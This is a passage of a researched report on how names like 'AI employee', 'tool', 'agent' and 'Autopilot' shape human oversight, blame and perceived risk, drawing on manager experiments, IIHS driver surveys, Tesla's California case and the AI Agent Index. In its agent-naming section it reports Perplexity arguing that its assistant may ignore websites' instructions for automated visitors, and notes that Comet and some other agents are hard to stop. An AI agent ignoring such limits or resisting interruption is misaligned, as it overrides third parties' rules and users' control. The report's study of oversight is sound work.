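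Wiles and colleagues marked their March 2026 draft as preliminary. HCAMag reports that the July 2026 version shows the same 16 percent figure for this minority and barely any effect for most managers.

### How far to trust the subgroup

A result found in only part of a sample is weaker evidence than an average effect across the whole sample, partly because the groups are smaller. If about 23 percent of the 813 managers worked at companies with agents on the chart, there were fewer than 200 of them, or roughly 60 for each introduction. A few unusually careless or careful people can shift the average of a group that small.

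Another reason is that researchers can divide a sample in many ways. If a label has no effect and researchers test it in twenty unrelated subgroups, each test has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). So it matters whether the researchers chose the subgroup before they saw the results. Bedard (2026) registered the trial reported in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* days before the experiment began, listing the three introductions and the main outcomes. The public entry does not mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public.

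The subgroup result still deserves some weight. The managers answered the question about charts a week before they read any introduction, so the label could not have influenced their answers. The difference is also plausible, because managers at companies with no AI employees may take the phrase as a figure of speech, while those who see an agent on the chart every day may take it literally. Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by how often they used AI, whether they worked in the technology industry and the size of their company, but none of these divisions reproduced the fall in accuracy or the rise in requests for review.

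The findings on responsibility are weaker. The difference between companies with and without agents on the chart was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance would produce such a result up to one time in ten. Company size also complicates the explanation, because companies that put agents on their charts tend to be large, while the AI employee label had more effect in smaller ones. The label moved between five and six points of responsibility to the AI in companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, compared with less than one point in larger companies.

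The experiment also cannot show that putting an agent on the chart makes managers careless, because the researchers randomised only the introductions. Companies had chosen whether to list their agents, and those that did differed from the rest in other ways. For example, 43 percent of respondents at companies that listed agents held the most junior of the three ranks surveyed, compared with 30 percent at the others. MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) nevertheless says the results suggest that embedding agents in formal roles "impacts the quality of human oversight". Adding the résumé screener to a hospital's chart might make its recruiters less careful, but nobody has tested this.

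Many readers will have seen a simplified version of the findings. BCG's notice of the Harvard Business Review article *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) says that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but does not mention that these were a minority of the managers. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, presented the same figure in MIT Technology Review as a finding about people in general. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, more carefully reported that the overall differences were too small to be statistically significant.

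### The accountability gap

A manager interviewed for the study said that when an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." The same manager had just pointed out that nobody would give the AI a bad performance review or withhold its bonus. Krass describes another organisation that has named its agent Kevin. When there is an error, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

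These remarks illustrate the accountability gap, the difference between who people feel is responsible and who can be made to answer for the work. Wiles and colleagues call it an "accountability wedge", and their experiment gives a rough idea of its size. They asked managers to divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents. In companies with AI agents on the org chart, managers who read about an AI tool gave the AI 19 points and themselves 51, while those who read about an AI employee gave the AI about 27 and themselves about 42.

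The word "tool" may narrow the gap, but it does not close it, contrary to what Margaryan and others who favour the word might hope. Across all companies, managers who had supposedly used an AI tool themselves still assigned it 14 points. Some of those points may have been meant for the vendor. The options were the manager, the team, the organisation's leadership, the AI system and "other", so managers had no obvious way to blame the company that made the software.

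Such a gap can harm an organisation even if nobody sues. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that combine people and AI, argues that responsibility for AI output at work currently rests on informal norms, which fail when something goes wrong. The team then cannot establish who owned the faulty work, it argues, and members learn to avoid blame instead of learning from the mistake. The paper does not measure this effect, but it could easily happen at the hospital. If the recruiters say that the screener rejected a good nurse, and the IT department says that the recruiters could have stopped the letter, both are right and nobody changes the five-day rule.

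### Feeling less responsible or expecting fewer errors

Wiles attributes the drop in accuracy to a shift in responsibility. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, she says, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve had made it. On this account, managers check less because they feel the errors are somebody else's problem. She also told HCAMag that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. This is a separate explanation, in which they check less because they expect fewer errors.

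Expecting fewer errors can be rational. *Delegation and Verification under AI* mathematically models a worker who decides how much to delegate to an AI and how much of its output to verify, given the effort of verifying. In the model, very small differences in how well people verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. Some workers become more valuable to their employer, while others delegate too much and check too little. This can happen without any psychological bias, because workers act on their own incentives, which differ from the employer's.

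Since the managers in the experiment all received the same documents, the effort of checking cannot by itself explain why the label would matter. But managers could treat ALEX-3's six months on the team as information about its quality, and one who checks less as a result is behaving much like the worker in the model. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If managers feel that the work is not theirs, the employer should make one of them answerable for it, but if they expect few errors, it may help more to tell them how many the system makes. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving ALEX-3 and the AI tool the same length of service and the same published error rate.

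### Drivers who share the blame with a tool

Much of the case for calling AI systems "tools" assumes that people who regard a system as a tool will not hold it responsible. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested this with 746 people, who read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The versions of the story differed in whether the assistant gave advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, whether it was active, and whether the car crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

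When the car crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible on average, and the assistant 47 points more, if the assistant was active rather than inactive. When the driver avoided a crash, an active assistant's rating was 137 points higher than an inactive one's and the driver's was 43 points lower, which gave the assistant about as much credit as the driver. The assistant received much more credit for success than blame for failure. After a crash, participants still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. Ratings were the same whether the assistant spoke or vibrated, which suggests that a human-sounding voice was not why participants held it partly responsible.

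Participants did this even though they strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool. Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other people the crash scenario with a warning device that did not use AI. Whether the device was active made no statistically significant difference to either rating. The word "AI" seems to have mattered more than the word "tool". If so, calling a product an "AI tool" may not have the effect that supporters of "tool" expect, because the word "AI" counteracts it.

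However, the contrast between the two devices is less sharp than it sounds. The second study was smaller, and because it was separate, participants were not randomly assigned to read about a device with or without AI. The driver's average rating also fell when the device without AI was active, by 17 points compared with 28 for the AI device. In both studies, participants judged a stranger in a story rather than deciding how closely to watch the road themselves.

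### Sentences that make the AI the actor

A writer can present a system as an agent without using the word, by making it the subject of a sentence. When doctors use Scan AI to find cancers early, a writer can say that "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI" or that "Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors". Earlier experiments showed that such wording affects how much people blame another person for an accident. Readers blamed Mrs. Smith more for a burning tablecloth, and held her liable for more money, when they read that she "toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin.

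*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) applied this to a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version described the model as the actor and the other as an instrument. The researchers recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and remembered the story well enough. Each student rated the responsibility of the AI, the patients and the company that created the AI on a scale from 1 to 100.

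The average ratings did not differ between the two versions. Overall, students held the company most responsible, at 70, followed by the AI at 49 and the patients at 43. Many ratings clustered at 0, 50 or 100, which makes averages a poor summary, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model that compares the order of the ratings. In this analysis, only students with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible when the text made it the actor. The researchers suggest that people who already have some idea of how AI works are less influenced by how a sentence describes it.

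Students also assigned the company less responsibility when the AI was the actor, as Brookings and Margaryan would fear. But this effect was stronger among students with more experience of AI, while those with less experience assigned more responsibility to the AI. The study therefore doesn't show that the same readers simply shifted blame from the company to its product. It tested 122 students and its effects vary by experience, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the subgroup result in the experiment on managers.

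A jury or a regulator would presumably learn much more about a case than these students did. The wording probably matters most when people read only one short account, such as a news report about a recall or a hospital's letter of apology. Earlier research on AI-made art found a related effect. Describing the software as an agent instead of a tool changed how people divided the credit among those involved.

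### Do people accept an AI teammate more readily?

Companies that give AI a humanlike role often hope that staff will use it more. Kropp and colleagues write that leaders expect such a role to make the technology feel less foreign, or to show investors and customers that the company is ambitious about AI. In their experiment, however, the AI employee label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI or spend time learning it, or more likely to see it as a way to improve their productivity. It did raise the share who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, from 58 to 69 percent.

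Other researchers compared the labels "tool", "support" and "teammate" in three studies with a total of 1,741 participants. In a survey of 751 employees who use AI at least once a week, those who thought of their AI as a teammate tended to accept it more and to attribute more of a mind to it, meaning an ability to plan and set goals, or to have feelings. A survey cannot show whether the label led to acceptance or whether people came to see a useful system as a teammate.

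The other two studies were experiments in which students imagined a newcomer joining their team. Students rated an AI newcomer slightly higher for planning and goal-setting when it was called a "teammate" instead of a "support" (4.68 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The label made no difference for a human newcomer, probably because students assume that any human can plan.

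The sharper comparison, between "tool" and "teammate", involved 505 students. Those who read about a teammate attributed more of a mind to the AI, and students who attributed more of a mind to it also found it more useful and were more willing to work with it. With attributed mind held constant, however, the label "teammate" lowered perceived usefulness, ease of interaction and willingness to interact. Because the two effects were opposed, the label showed no clear overall relationship with two of these three measures. Some students may have found it odd or presumptuous to call software a teammate, but the experiment did not establish why the negative effect arose.

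None of the students checked any work, so these studies don't measure oversight directly. The experiments so far suggest that calling a good system an "employee" or "teammate" does little or nothing to persuade people to use it. If so, a company has little reason to take the risk that Wiles and colleagues describe by choosing these labels for software whose work people have to check, though it might accept some loss of care in return for a reliable increase in use.

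### Where the findings conflict

Across the experiments, people readily assigned some responsibility to AI, even when they saw it as a tool. The effect of wording also seemed to depend on the audience. Managers responded to "AI employee" mainly at companies that already used such roles, and the students who blamed AI more when it was the subject of the sentence were those with little experience of it. In both studies, the average effect of wording alone was small or undetectable.

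*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an apparently opposite effect, in which merely pairing a person with an AI leads others to assign the person more responsibility, even when this is unwarranted. An employee who makes lending or hiring decisions with an AI may therefore get more than a fair share of the blame for errors that came largely from the system, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Holding people more responsible could help prevent accountability gaps, but it could also make the employee a scapegoat.

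The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Wiles's managers were dividing responsibility that included their own, so they had a motive to spare themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* is about the effect of an AI's presence, not its label, on how responsibility falls on a human teammate. Both findings could hold at the hospital. A recruiter might blame the screener for a wrongful rejection, while the applicant and the head of recruitment blamed the recruiter. The recruiter would then check the screener's work less and be held more responsible for its mistakes.

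Advice to managers conflicts too. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents "less like new technology and more like employees", by which Fuller means defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, with humans still responsible for oversight. Wiles and colleagues would probably agree with most of this, since they recommend a named human owner for each agent and minimum standards of review. Fuller and Wiles's group disagree about whether the comparison with employees helps. A company can evaluate the screener every month and restrict what it may do without giving it a first name or a place on the organization chart, and the evidence on labels gives some reason to leave those out.

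### Checking over months of real work

All these experiments were short. The managers had 20 minutes with documents from a fictional employer, and the other participants read a story or a scenario. At work, a recruiter would use the same screener every day and gradually learn where it goes wrong. The label might then matter less, because the recruiter would rely on experience instead of the assumptions it prompted. Or the recruiter might get used to a "colleague" that rarely makes obvious mistakes, and stop reading the letters. The existing results do not show which is more likely.

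These experiments also did not compare how people check the same work under the names "assistant" and "agent", although vendors use these labels most and many companies choose between them. The researchers did not follow a real error to see whom an employer disciplined or whether the vendor paid anything. The accountability gap in these studies is the difference between people's opinions and what the law or an employer could do, so it does not show who escaped consequences in practice.

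A field experiment could answer some of this. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026), a study registered in July 2026, is under way in a promising setting, a large consulting firm whose employees can train "AI coworkers" on their own knowledge. The firm will give half of the employees credit for the agents they create, through recognition, visibility and chances of promotion, but it is not varying what it calls the agents. To measure the label's effect on oversight, a firm like this could introduce the same agent as a "coworker" in some offices and a "tool" in others, plant a few harmless errors in its work each month, and count how many the staff catch over a year.

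## Whether product names tell the public what a system can do and how risky it is

An employee who works with the same AI agent for a year can learn where it goes wrong, but someone choosing a car or a web browser may know little about it beyond its name and advertising. If the name or advertising gives a false idea of what the system can do, the user may supervise it too little, or may not realise that it needs supervision at all.

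### The same system under different terms

Langer and colleagues varied only the term for a decision-making system and found that it affected some opinions strongly and others not at all. In their first study, each participant saw one of ten terms, without any description of a system, and rated it on six properties. The term explained 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 36 percent in how tangible it seemed. This is unsurprising, since most people can picture a robot but not a "sophisticated statistical model". The term explained less of the variation in perceived competence (18 percent), controllability and likeness to humans (14 percent each) and complexity (11 percent). Participants thought "artificial intelligence" harder to control than a "computer program" and more competent than a "decision support system".

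The same participants then compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather, reading X-rays and evaluating job interviews. The term made no significant difference. Participants expected systems to be worse than humans at evaluating interviews, whatever the system was called. Langer and colleagues suspect that the explicit comparison led people to treat every term as meaning "not a human". Alternatively, a name may affect general impressions of competence more than expectations about a particular task. If so, the name would influence a hospital less when it asks whether software can screen nurses' applications than when it asks whether the software is any good.

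In the second study, participants read about a worker called Chris. In one version a system told him which machine part to check, and in the other it rated his calls with customers. People considered an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" fairer than "artificial intelligence". They also trusted these two, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". The term had no effect on answers to a longer set of questions about procedural justice, such as whether the procedure was free of bias. The "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for judging Chris's calls and the least favourable for assigning his maintenance work.

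Every version of the story stated that the system decided "autonomously without human intervention", so participants, unlike buyers of a product called an "assistant" or "agent", did not have to guess from the name how much it did alone. Neither study measured perceived risk directly, although controllability is closely related.

### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three five-minute videos about language models, or no video. A video of that length can convey more than a single term. The "machine" video explained how a model predicts the next word, the "tool" video described uses such as summarising text, and the "companion" video presented models as social partners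 that might connect with their users. Participants then rated, from one to seven, how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

Only the companion video changed these ratings, which averaged 2.76 in the group that watched it and 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings for emotional capacities rose from 1.62 to 2.15, which is still near the bottom of the scale. Hardly anyone in any group thought that models get tired.

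The results for the tool video suggest that the word "tool" may not keep users wary. People who watched it trusted the output of language models more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31). They were also more confident of getting a model to do what they wanted than people who had watched nothing (5.39 versus 4.70). That confidence may have come from the video's practical guidance rather than its framing. But vendors who call their products tools also tend to explain how useful they are, as Poudyal found that scholars do.

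Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants, then gave them eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. One, for example, stated both that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is completely banned. Overall, the videos had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with Theta. But when an answer contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video agreed with it less often than the other participants did. Explaining how the system produces its answers seems to have helped a little, while framing it as a tool did not.

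Using the system also weakened some of the impressions that the videos left. Among people who watched the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's answers rated language models' cognitive capacities lower than those who had not (5.41 versus 5.83). The drop was similar after the tool video. Names and advertising may therefore matter most before a person has used a product. With a car, experience may correct a false impression too late, because the first mistake can be fatal.

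### What drivers thought "Autopilot" allowed

Tesla began using the name Autopilot in 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability in 2016. Cars with these features can steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Both features are Level 2 on a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering organisation. The scale runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself under all conditions.

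The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, tested five names for Level 2 systems: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, used by both Audi and Acura. Its 2018 telephone survey, published in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), covered a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, without the brand or any other information about the systems. IIHS reported in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using "Autopilot", compared with three percent for the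 other names.

This is unusually direct evidence that a name affects how risky people think a system is, but it probably overstates the effect on owners, who also see the manual, the dashboard warnings and how the car behaves. Tesla's manual described the steering function as a "hands-on feature". IIHS also listed fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. These crashes show that some drivers did not follow the manual, but they do not show that the name was the reason.

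In a later IIHS study of owners, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that an activity they considered unsafe in normal driving became safe with the system on, although "Super Cruise" had sounded less permissive than "Autopilot" in the telephone survey. Users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were the least likely to say so. The difference among owners is probably due partly to Cadillac's television commercials, which showed drivers clapping along to a song, and partly to Super Cruise itself, which monitors the driver's eyes with a camera instead of requiring hands on the wheel. IIHS thinks the word "Assist" helped present Nissan's system as an aid, but adds that the owners of the different cars also differed in other ways, including sex.

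### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It objected to both product names and to a sentence on Tesla's website that described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. Tesla also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech.

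An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025, found the names misleading, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December but reduced the penalty. According to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it would not suspend the manufacturing licence, and Tesla had 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot" or have its sales licence suspended for a month. In February 2026 the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing.

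Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek (2026) pointed out that this steered owners towards Full Self-Driving, which costs $99 a month. The DMV's case thus led Tesla to drop the name that suggests an aircraft's autopilot, but Tesla kept the one that literally promises a self-driving car, adding only "Supervised". The IIHS survey is too old to show whether "Supervised" makes drivers more careful.

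Tesla has sued to overturn the decision. It argues that the DMV presented no evidence that Californian consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The IIHS survey is only partial evidence against this argument, because it shows that many drivers draw the wrong conclusion from the name alone, while Tesla's customers also saw warnings.

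Tesla has been more flexible in Europe, where it needs regulators' approval before it can sell the system. In October 2026 it began calling the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the old name on its American site (Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026). Germany's transport ministry had called "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible for the car. According to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026), Tesla offered the new name in talks with the German transport minister, who now supports EU-wide approval.

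The talks also changed what the car may do. Germany will support a version that can exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allows up to 50 percent. That restriction surely matters more to a pedestrian than the name does. The advertising has hardly changed. Lambert found that the German page was a translation of the American one with a new product name. It still claims that the system is seven times safer than human drivers and ends with a section headed "The future is autonomous". If advertising shaped the expectations of Super Cruise owners, a new name on the same page may do little to change what buyers expect.

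American buyers have had less success than regulators. Judge Rita Lin had allowed thousands of Californians to sue Tesla together over a statement on its website that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. An appeals court reversed her decision in October 2026 because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the statement (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false. A product name might be easier to challenge in this respect, since it is hard to buy a product without seeing its name.

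### Agents, copilots and names that reveal nothing

AI companies use different kinds of names for their products. LinkedIn sells a Hiring Assistant, Workday sells a Recruiting Agent, and Microsoft uses "Copilot" as a brand. Some employers introduce agents to their staff as coworkers or employees. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products, all of which can act with some independence. To be included, a system had to be able to take at least three actions with other software in a row, pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, and change things on a computer rather than just chat.

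Thirteen of the 30 names listed on the AI Agent Index website contain the word "agent", if Salesforce's Agentforce counts. None contains "assistant", "coworker" or "employee", perhaps because the Index leaves out products built for a single profession. For most of the others, such as Comet, Manus or Neon, readers can't tell from the name how much the product does by itself.

The word "agent" is also a poor guide to which products need watching. Ten of the thirteen business products have it in their names, but only one of the five browser products does. A cautious person who looked for the word would miss most of the browser products, even though Staufer and colleagues found that these work at the two highest of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, where the user approves occasional steps or only observes.

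The table compares some of these names with what Staufer and colleagues recorded about the products at the end of 2025. Companies may have changed the settings since.

| Product | What the name suggests | What it does without approval | What it leaves to the user or customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in ordinary chat | A conversation | Carries out one set of actions, then waits | Every new request |
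| ChatGPT Agent | A system that acts | Works on websites, but asks before sensitive steps such as checkout | Approving those steps |
| Perplexity's Comet | Nothing about autonomy | Continues to the end once started | Waiting, since it is hard to step in before it finishes |
| Microsoft's Copilot Agents | Both a helper and an actor | Once installed, can respond to an event such as a new e-mail with nobody involved | Setting the triggers, actions and limits beforehand |
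| HubSpot's Breeze Agents | A system that acts | Asks for approval by default, but can work without it when an event starts it | Deciding which actions need approval |

The public can learn even less from a product's name about who is responsible. Companies that sell agent-building software to businesses generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI offer safeguards that customers can choose whether to use. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product. The seller cannot foresee every use, and customers have no way to inspect the model. If a hospital built its résumé screener this way, it would have to tell applicants about the software and decide which rejections need a recruiter's approval, even though the word "agent" might suggest that the product handles both.

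Perplexity goes further in borrowing from human roles, arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch web pages and should therefore be free to ignore the instructions that websites post for automated visitors. It uses the label to claim permission from third parties as well as to describe its product to buyers. But users cannot easily interrupt Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, whereas a human assistant would normally stop when told to.

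### Simpler software sold as agents

Some product names instead imply independence that the software lacks. The research firm Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for the rebranding as agents of AI assistants, chatbots and similar products that have no significant ability to act by themselves. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were genuine, and predicted that buyers would cancel more than 40 percent of agentic projects by the end of 2027, as Cyprus Mail (2025) reported. A Gartner analyst told ITPro that many uses promoted as agentic did not need an agent.

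The figure of 130 depends on what Gartner considers "significant", and it is probably out of date. The same analyst thought models were not yet mature enough to achieve complex business goals by themselves, and models have improved a lot since then. A vendor whose "agent" was a chatbot in early 2025 may well have made the name accurate by connecting it to a better model.

Buyers' complaints offer some support for the idea that some products sold as agents are mislabelled. In a survey by Gartner (2025), 45 percent of marketing technology leaders who were testing or using agents said that vendors' products fell short of the promised business performance. But half of the leaders surveyed also said that their own organisations lacked the technical basis for using agents, so a real agent could disappoint them as much as a mislabelled chatbot.

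The AI Agent Index does not show how common agent washing is, because its entry criteria are designed to exclude products that are agents in name only. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30, but they also rejected products for being too specialised or too little known, so the other 65 are not a count of false agents. A buyer could still use their criteria to judge that a product is wrongly labelled an agent if it cannot take three actions in a row without instructions, or cannot change anything outside the conversation.

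The résumé screener does only one narrow job, so it would not meet the criteria either, yet it rejects people. For oversight, a chatbot sold as an agent is often the lesser problem, because a hospital that reviews it too strictly loses some time and money. The indirect harm could be greater, because a review committee that finds that one "agent" after another can only answer questions may stop taking the word seriously. It may then treat the next product as another chatbot, even if that product sends letters at night.

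### What developers disclose

If product names are unreliable, buyers can look for public documents. Staufer and colleagues searched public sources for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 products and found that the gaps were concentrated in safety. They asked eight questions about each product's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 questions.

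Developers of only four products had published a system card, a document on a system's safety and testing, for the agent itself and not just for the model inside it. The four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Tests of the model alone do not cover an agent's tools, memory and permissions, which also affect its behaviour. For 25 products, developers disclosed no internal safety test results, and for 23 there was no information about tests by outsiders. Nine had published scores showing how capable their products were.

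Disclosure also lagged behind autonomy. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers of only four of the thirteen most autonomous products had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent. Staufer and colleagues found none for Comet, which was among the most autonomous of all. Four products that work by themselves, including HubSpot's Breeze, had no documented way to stop them. Of the 30 products, 21 had no documented practice of telling users or others by default that they were dealing with AI.

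A blank in the Index does not prove that a company skipped a test. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence, and did not test the products. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. A company might also keep its results private for commercial reasons. Either way, the public cannot tell from the name or the documents whether anyone has checked how the agent behaves.

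### Names that promise too much or too little

A name can mislead people about a system's ability (how well it does its job) or its autonomy (how much it does without asking). The name "Autopilot" overstated ability. Drivers who believed it expected the car to handle situations it couldn't, and thought they could look away. Something similar may have happened to the managers who caught fewer errors in the work of an "AI employee" at companies that already listed such employees on their organization charts.

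The name "Copilot" can understate a system's autonomy. Feng and colleagues noted that the metaphor suits a system whose user stays in charge, but an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot software can act on an incoming e-mail when nobody is watching. If the hospital's personnel department builds its résumé screener with this software, a purchasing officer who knows Copilot as a feature that tidies up e-mails may see no reason to ask what starts the screener or who can stop it.

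A familiar name can also become misleading when a company adds functions under it. A person who has used ChatGPT for two years to answer questions may not expect it to place an order. Staufer and colleagues raise this concern about chat products in general, because a single interface handles everything from answering questions to acting on websites, and users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the conversation. ChatGPT Agent's approval step before checkout reduces this danger, probably more than a new name would.

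Surveys and a regulator's findings support the claim that "Autopilot" led drivers to expect too much. There is less evidence that modest names lead to too little review. That claim is based mainly on comparing names with product documentation, and no experiment described so far has measured the effect. Customers complain when a product does less than its name suggested, and regulators can respond under false advertising law. Customers have less reason to complain when an "assistant" does more than they expected, which may be why this problem gets less attention. In Comet's case, the objection came from Amazon, whose site it was visiting, rather than from a shopper.

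Changing a name to correct one misunderstanding can also make the other worse. If the hospital's vendor renamed its screener from "agent" to "assistant" because it makes too many mistakes to be called an agent, recruiters might sensibly trust its rankings less. But they might also assume that it waits for their approval before it sends anything. An accurate name for an unreliable system that acts alone would have to convey both facts, which is hard to do in a single word.

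### Numbered levels of autonomy

Numbered levels are one way around this problem. Engineers have used them since Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles in the 1970s. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE scale for cars as proof that such levels can support both regulation and industry practice. For agents that companies build for their own use, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter controls at higher levels. A company following it would have to place tighter controls on an agent that only reports what it has done than on one that consults its user throughout, whether its staff call them copilots or colleagues.

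Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". An independent body would assess an agent and certify its level of autonomy, so that other developers and other agents could predict its behaviour. This has an advantage over any rule about names because the vendor would no longer be the one describing the product. However, it would require testing agents for autonomy, and most existing tests measure only whether an agent completes its task.

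There is no agreed scale for classifying AI agents yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes levels based on how well the agent performs from those based on the agent's role and those based on the user's role. These scales sometimes use the same word for different roles. On a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, Level 2 is "AI as a consultant", which gives advice when a person asks for it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant at Level 3 is the user, whom the agent asks for advice while it leads the work. A buyer who remembered only the word "consultant" could confuse who advises whom.

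A single autonomy level also describes many products poorly. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent between Levels 2 and 4, depending on the task. HubSpot's Breeze is at Levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs an agent and at Level 5 once an event can start that agent automatically. A certificate would have to give the highest level a customer can switch on, which would make cautious customers' agents look more autonomous than they are, or apply to each installation separately, which would cost much more.

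Levels work better when they describe a single action rather than a whole product, as the résumé screener shows. The recruiter sets the criteria and the minimum score, much as an operator would at Level 1. But the letters then go out unless somebody intervenes, which makes the recruiter an observer at Level 5. If the hospital required a recruiter's approval before the screener could reject more than twenty people in a night, sending letters would drop to about Level 4. The level for sending letters is the one that should concern an auditor.

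The level also doesn't measure how much harm a system can do. Breeze works mostly with a company's own databases, which limits the damage it can cause outside the company, even at Level 5. Feng and colleagues' program that runs calculations in the background could do even less harm at the same level. A hospital would therefore need to consider two numbers, one for how independently the system works and one for what it can affect, which would be harder to remember than a single number.

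The public also has to see the level and understand it. Tesla's system was at Level 2 when it was called Autopilot, and the German ministry's description of "Tesla Assisted Driving", in which the driver watches the road throughout, also fits Level 2. Regulators could judge the names against the scale, but the drivers IIHS telephoned heard only the names. People can miss accurate information even when it is shown to them. IIHS showed 80 other volunteers videos of a Mercedes-Benz dashboard with icons for its Level 2 features, and most of those without training struggled to notice when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane. A short introduction to the icons helped many people notice, but they often still could not explain why it had stopped.

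## Whether renaming a system changes who reviews it inside government

A system's name can affect who reviews it inside government if it influences the category an official picks on a form, since that category determines which board or council, if any, will examine the system. Renaming a system could keep it from reviewers where officials go by names or familiar categories, but should change little where they sort systems by what they do. Governments have renamed enough systems to allow some comparison, though the new name usually came with other changes, such as new software or a new sponsor.

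### A robot dog filed as a camera

The best-documented case comes from New York City, where the review of a police surveillance technology depends on whether it is classed as new. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which the city council passed in 2020, requires the police to publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use any new surveillance technology. Members of the public then have 45 days to comment. The police commissioner must consider the comments, and the police must publish a final policy within another 45 days. When the police enhance a technology they already have, or use it in a new way, they only have to publish an addendum to the existing policy, and the public gets no formal chance to comment.

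The police therefore have a reason to describe new equipment as an addition to something older, and the act does not specify where an enhancement ends and a new technology begins. The act defines surveillance technology by function. The definition covers equipment and software that can collect or process video, location, biometric and similar information, but excludes routine office equipment. The dispute was over which policy a robot with cameras belonged in, and nobody seems to have argued that the robot fell outside the definition.

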